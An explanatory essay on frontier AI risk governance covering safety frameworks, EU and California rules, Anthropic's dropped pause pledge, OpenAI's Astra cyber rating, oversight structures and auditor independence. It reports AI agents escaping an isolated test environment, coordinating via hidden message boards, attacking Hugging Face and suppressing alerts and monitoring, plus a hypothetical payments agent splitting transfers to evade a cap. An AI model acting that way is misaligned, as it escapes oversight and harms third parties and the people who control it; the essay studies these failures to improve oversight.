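Anthropic's policy requires its regular risk reports to acknowledge a high absolute risk even when the company's own contribution is small. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. These rules make such comparisons visible inside one company, but they don't limit the total risk from all companies.

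### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which draws on aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

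The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best developer on every criterion. Its total would be 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because they concentrated on a fixed list of risks, such as weapons and cyber attacks.

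These scores partly reflect the researchers' view of what a good framework contains, and three of the six had helped write the proposal that supplied the criteria. The researchers want a tolerance to state both the probability and the severity of harm, so a company loses marks if it states no probability because it believes none is defensible. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could presumably improve its score by promising to keep the chance of disaster below 1%, even if nobody could check the promise.

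Stelling and colleagues' complaint about vague wording holds whether or not one prefers numbers. They found that most companies say they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate", and often do not make clear who makes the final decision. An outsider can't tell whether a company has broken such a promise. The scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, and they predate the changes Anthropic made to its policy in February 2026.

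### The European code and California's law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's duties apply either way. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

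The code calls for acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. A developer can define these as levels of model capability if the levels are measurable and include at least one the model has not reached. It can also use other criteria if it justifies them. When it applies the criteria, it must leave a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail. It should go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

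Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words, such as "unlikely" combined with "high impact". The code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define the term. Developers choose the level of risk they consider acceptable, although the Commission can challenge their choice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they manage risks from models used only inside the company. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but it does not set a maximum probability for such an incident.

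A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can legally weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The fines give cautious developers an incentive to keep their commitments vague, because precise commitments are easier to break.

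The law does not necessarily apply to a company's best-known promises. Anthropic says it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays criticism from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its scaling policy and has no binding provisions on internal use of its models.

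### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, contained a much firmer promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without measures that would keep the risks acceptable.

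Anthropic abandoned that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the cautious one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

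The current version still includes a promise to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models, which can automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
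| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' safety measures, and delay as needed to do so |
| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the race that people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even where it has made no promise, but that leaves the decision to managers who will be under pressure at the time. Its argument about rivals is serious, since a lone pause might achieve little, but it supports a rule that binds every developer more than it supports trusting each developer's judgement. Like Lehman's managers, Anthropic's leaders relaxed a limit that had become inconvenient, though Anthropic published its new rule and its reasons.

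The threshold for highly capable models soon proved hard to apply. Anthropic considers it met if AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it met if the company observes or expects two years' progress, at the earlier rate, in one year, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold does not apply if AI only keeps progress from slowing.

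The research group METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. It found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The threshold of two lies well inside that interval, so the measurement could not show whether it had been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

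Five days later, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the threshold's definition includes progress that the company expects but has not yet made.

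Crossing the threshold leads to plans for closer monitoring and stronger security, and to outside review of risk reports with important passages removed. It does not by itself require a halt. Anthropic nevertheless announced on 30 November that it would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) also describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

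Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay and presented it as a precaution. This is good evidence that the company's managers will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, but much weaker evidence that the threshold can force them to. Amodei also called for regulators to have the power to block the training or release of models whose risks they consider unacceptable, which would address the problem of rivals continuing while one developer delays.

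### Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI kept a stricter written rule. Its 2025 framework said that if a model reached the Critical level, the company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had.

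Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system. It took control of a computer through the browser when someone opened a file, and combined several flaws to gain full control of the operating system.

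The definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems, but the published expert tests covered only one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI could probably have argued that Astra fell short of the threshold. It chose the more cautious reading, which is the right way to apply a threshold when the evidence is incomplete.

The effect on development is harder to judge. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the stronger safeguards to both the evidence about Astra and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, so the threshold alone might not have stopped any training. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place and four days before it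 announced the classification.

The classification did affect who could use Astra. OpenAI planned to make the model widely available, but it limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders. For everyone else, it trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests and added monitors that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the monitors could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A threshold triggers these restrictions and interruptions without measuring whether the reduction in risk justifies them.

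Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests designed to bypass its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. The real chance could be much lower, because other filters check requests and OpenAI watches for suspicious accounts. It could be higher if attackers share methods that work. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but did not say what probability would be sufficient.

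OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, designed the safeguards and decided that they were good enough. But it accepted delays and restrictions that a company interested only in sales would have avoided. OpenAI says it has since held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

A second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November. It had helped to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the widely used Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave it first to a few vetted customers and planned to extend access within weeks to all approved users of its most advanced security programme. Each extension can change the risk without changing the model's rating. The rating's meaning may also change, since OpenAI said in August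 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

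## Risk owners, auditors and boards

A payment cap or a capability threshold is useful only if someone notices a breach and has the authority to act on it. Many organisations divide this work using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors adopted it in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and revised it in 2020.

| Line | At the payments firm | Work |
|---|---|---|
| First | Head of payments, engineers, duty managers | Run the AI agent and manage its risks from day to day |
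| Second | Risk team | Advises the first line, monitors its risks and challenges its decisions |
| Third | Internal auditors | Check whether the other two lines do what they claim |

The board oversees all three lines and sets the risk appetite. The head of internal audit should report directly to the board. Otherwise, executives could keep the auditors' criticism of their work from reaching it.

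The model can also give false comfort, because staff in each line may expect another line to catch a problem. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking concluded that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had blurred, and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (McGee, 2024), a study of how British financial firms manage AI, cites earlier research that such structures do not work well without a sound risk culture.

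Directors can fail without making a decision. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell, a Texas company, killed three people in 2015. A shareholder sued the directors, and in 2019 Delaware's highest court allowed the case to go ahead, which judges there rarely do. According to the complaint, managers had received warnings about hygiene, but the board had no food-safety committee and no procedure for hearing about them. The court considered whether the directors had tried to set up a way to learn about the company's most important risk, not whether they had estimated the probability of an outbreak.

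### Duties that need no probability

A risk owner needs the power to act and a deputy with the same power. The payments firm's head of payments can switch the agent off, but it also runs at night and while she is on holiday. If the duty manager needs her permission to stop it, no one on duty can act until they reach her.

A stopping rule should name the event, the action, the person who takes it and the person who can allow a restart. The firm can calculate the rule's cost without knowing how likely a disaster is. If the agent sets off 20 alarms a year and each resulting shutdown costs £2,000 in clerks' overtime, the rule costs £40,000 a year. It pays for itself if it prevents one £10 million failure in 250 years.

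Staff can report incidents and near misses without judging how likely a worse one is, but they need to know that a report won't ruin them. American pilots who unintentionally break a rule and promptly report it to NASA's confidential reporting system can usually avoid a penalty. A firm that adopts a similar policy should expect more reports at first, even if its operations are no more dangerous than before.

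Dissent also needs protection. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the objection. A rule that objections must be written down and sent with the recommendation would have put it in front of those officials, without anyone having to agree on the probability that a seal would fail.

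### An alarm about the agent

Suppose an engineer at the payments firm notices that the agent has got round the £20,000 daily cap by splitting a £30,000 payment into two of £15,000 and sending them on successive days. The customer asked for £30,000 to be sent, so nobody has lost money. The firm's stopping rule does not apply, because it covers only unauthorised transfers.

| Who has the alarm | What should happen | How it can stall | Remedy |
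|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Tells the duty manager at once | It looks like a harmless quirk, and no rule covers it | Extend the stopping rule to any attempt to get round a control |
| Duty manager | Switches the agent off and tells the risk team | She waits for the head of payments, whose bonus depends on the agent | Let her stop it without permission |
| Risk team | Looks for other split payments and tells the risk committee that day | It has 40 other alarms, and this one has no score | Deal with unscored alarms first |
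| Risk committee | Tells the board what happened and who disagrees about it | Its summary describes "a minor settings issue, now fixed" | Attach the engineer's own words |
| Board | Decides whether the agent may restart | It next meets in six weeks | Let the chair call a meeting the same day |

If each of the four handovers succeeds 80% of the time, the board will hear about only 41% of such alarms (0.8^4). If the engineer can also write directly to internal audit, and half of those reports reach the board, the share rises to about 60%. Improving the second route can't raise it above 80%, because the engineer still has to recognise the problem and report it.

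Internal auditors can test the whole reporting chain by planting a harmless alarm and timing how long it takes to reach the board. Directors would learn more from this than from a policy that describes how alarms are supposed to reach them.

### Does ERM work?

Researchers have mostly tested ERM by asking whether companies that use it are worth more. In *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, Robert Hoyt and Andre Liebenberg (2011) studied publicly traded American insurers. They searched public documents for signs of ERM, such as the appointment of a chief risk officer, and compared each insurer's market value with the book value of its assets. Insurers with ERM were valued about 20% higher, after allowing for other differences.

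*Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?* (Michael McShane, Anil Nair and Elzotbek Rustambekov, 2011) used Standard & Poor's ratings of 82 insurers to distinguish good programmes from weak ones. Firm value increased with the rating at the lower levels, where insurers mainly controlled each risk separately, but did not increase further at the highest ratings, which went to insurers that managed their risks together. Controlling risks separately may therefore account for much of the benefit, though a sample of 82 could easily be too small to detect a modest extra gain.

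Later reviews did not settle the matter. Philip Bromiley and colleagues (2015), including all three researchers from the ratings study, found that researchers defined and measured ERM in too many ways. Sorin Anton and Anca Nucu (2020) found mixed results in their review.

Well-run companies may be more likely to adopt ERM, which would make it appear to add more value than it does. Suppose ERM has no effect on value. Of 100 insurers, 50 are well run and worth $1.20 for every dollar of assets, while the other 50 are worth $1.00. If 40 of the well-run insurers and 10 of the others adopt ERM, the adopters will be worth $1.16 on average and the rest $1.04, so ERM will appear to add about 12%. Hoyt and Liebenberg tried to correct for this by also modelling which insurers adopt ERM, but the correction depends on how accurate that model is.

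Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) looked at losses as well as value in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk departments, using measures such as the chief risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme share price falls during it. This is better evidence for a powerful second line, although a cautious bank might both pay its risk officer well and lend carefully.

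None of these studies shows whether ERM prevents rare harm to outsiders. If each company causes a disaster once in 10,000 years on average, a study of 100 companies over eight years has a 92% chance of including no disasters. Even if it did include one, the company's share price would reflect only the shareholders' part of the loss.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's later technical report shows when its staff noticed something wrong.

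| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board and the hacking test behind it | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
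| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in between 11 and 13 July | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity at OpenAI | Investigators linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role a day later |

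OpenAI's monitoring produced a useful alert two weeks before the attack, but it did not reach the people who needed it. Responders knew about the agents' message board on 27 June. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of the 5 July response did not know the board existed or understand its significance. They repaired the service and allowed the tests to restart. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access and set up another message board.

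No agent had attacked Hugging Face by 27 June, so that day's decision looks worse in hindsight. But the responders already had evidence that agents were getting round controls meant to isolate them. A stopping rule written in advance could have covered that event, just as the payments firm's rule could cover split payments. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

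Stopping the agents also took time. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped training and using the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running. A company needs an up-to-date record of where its models are running before it can rely on an order to stop them. OpenAI also delayed its larger training runs.

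In August OpenAI announced that the most severe alerts would page staff at any hour. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The test on 27 June continued because nobody had decided that it had to stop. Under the new rule, pausing is the default, so nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster.

OpenAI also said it would define which behaviours staff must escalate and who can pause or restart a system. It was still developing tools to end tests automatically when nobody answered a page. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practices, but the report does not show when that committee first heard about the warnings in May and June.

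OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company improved the monitors using lessons from the attack, so they may work less well against a different kind of misbehaviour. The monitors also have to keep working, and OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to a lawsuit described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

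California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed that lawsuit on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told his office about losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

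The count of 80 is hard to compare with other companies' figures, because a developer that investigates less will find fewer incidents. If regulators punish a company mainly for the incidents it reports, they give its rivals a reason not to look for their own. Penalties for hiding incidents would partly avoid this problem. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally using independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

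### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI's account of who noticed what still has no independent confirmation. METR agreed to examine the agents' behaviour, but its investigation did not cover how OpenAI responded, what OpenAI planned to change or the earlier incidents during training.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to work inside AI companies while the companies develop their models. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before the model was finished, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. The decision of 27 June supports this argument, because no test of the model could have shown how the on-call staff would respond to an alert.

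In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and its November review of the company's July models showed that it was willing to publish awkward findings.

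OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave |
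| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find faults |

These are short pilots with limited access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce will stay for six weeks. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

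OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Starting with a pilot is reasonable, but the limits on access would hide the kind of failure that occurred before the July attack. An evaluator could find that failure by asking the May team whom it had told or by reading the messages staff exchanged on 27 June, but not by examining the model's code.

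### The White House accord and Illinois's audit law

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but not a legal penalty.

OpenAI presents its embedded evaluators as part of its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks that may be fair, but notes that the company did not mention the stronger promise of employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made on 12 September. OpenAI also had a board safety committee before it signed, so it could comply on that point without changing anything. To be useful, such a committee would need to hear about an alarm while staff could still stop the test.

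Illinois's audit law makes outside review a legal duty, so a developer can't let it lapse when a pilot ends. How much an audit achieves depends on the standard the auditor applies. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, a company with a vague framework will pass more easily. California's disclosure law already has this problem. An occasional audit would also have been too slow to catch the July attack, which came two weeks after the June alert. But auditors could check beforehand who has the authority to stop a test at night, and whether anyone has practised stopping one.

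### Who chooses the auditor?

An auditor may hesitate to criticise a company it depends on for income. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from other work for the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the fee.

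METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also acknowledged that, while drafting and negotiating the text, it considered whether its conduct might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

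METR replies that it stands by its conclusions and that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. After METR pointed out gaps in the evidence, OpenAI invited its team back twice, extending a planned two-day visit to six days. This is a good defence of METR's report, since outsiders would have learned much less without OpenAI's cooperation, but a weaker defence of a permanent system, because a company can stop inviting an investigator who embarrasses it.

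Some of the new terms address this problem. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from OpenAI, includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Such explanations help readers judge how much to trust a report, but they can't show what the evaluators would have found with better access.

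*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a more thorough remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors, who drew their pay from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

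The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of random assignment. Pollution is also easier to measure again than an AI model's intentions. But a regulator could use the same arrangement for AI developers by assigning evaluators and paying them from a fund that every developer contributes to. It would also need the power to require access, or a developer could keep out an evaluator it disliked.
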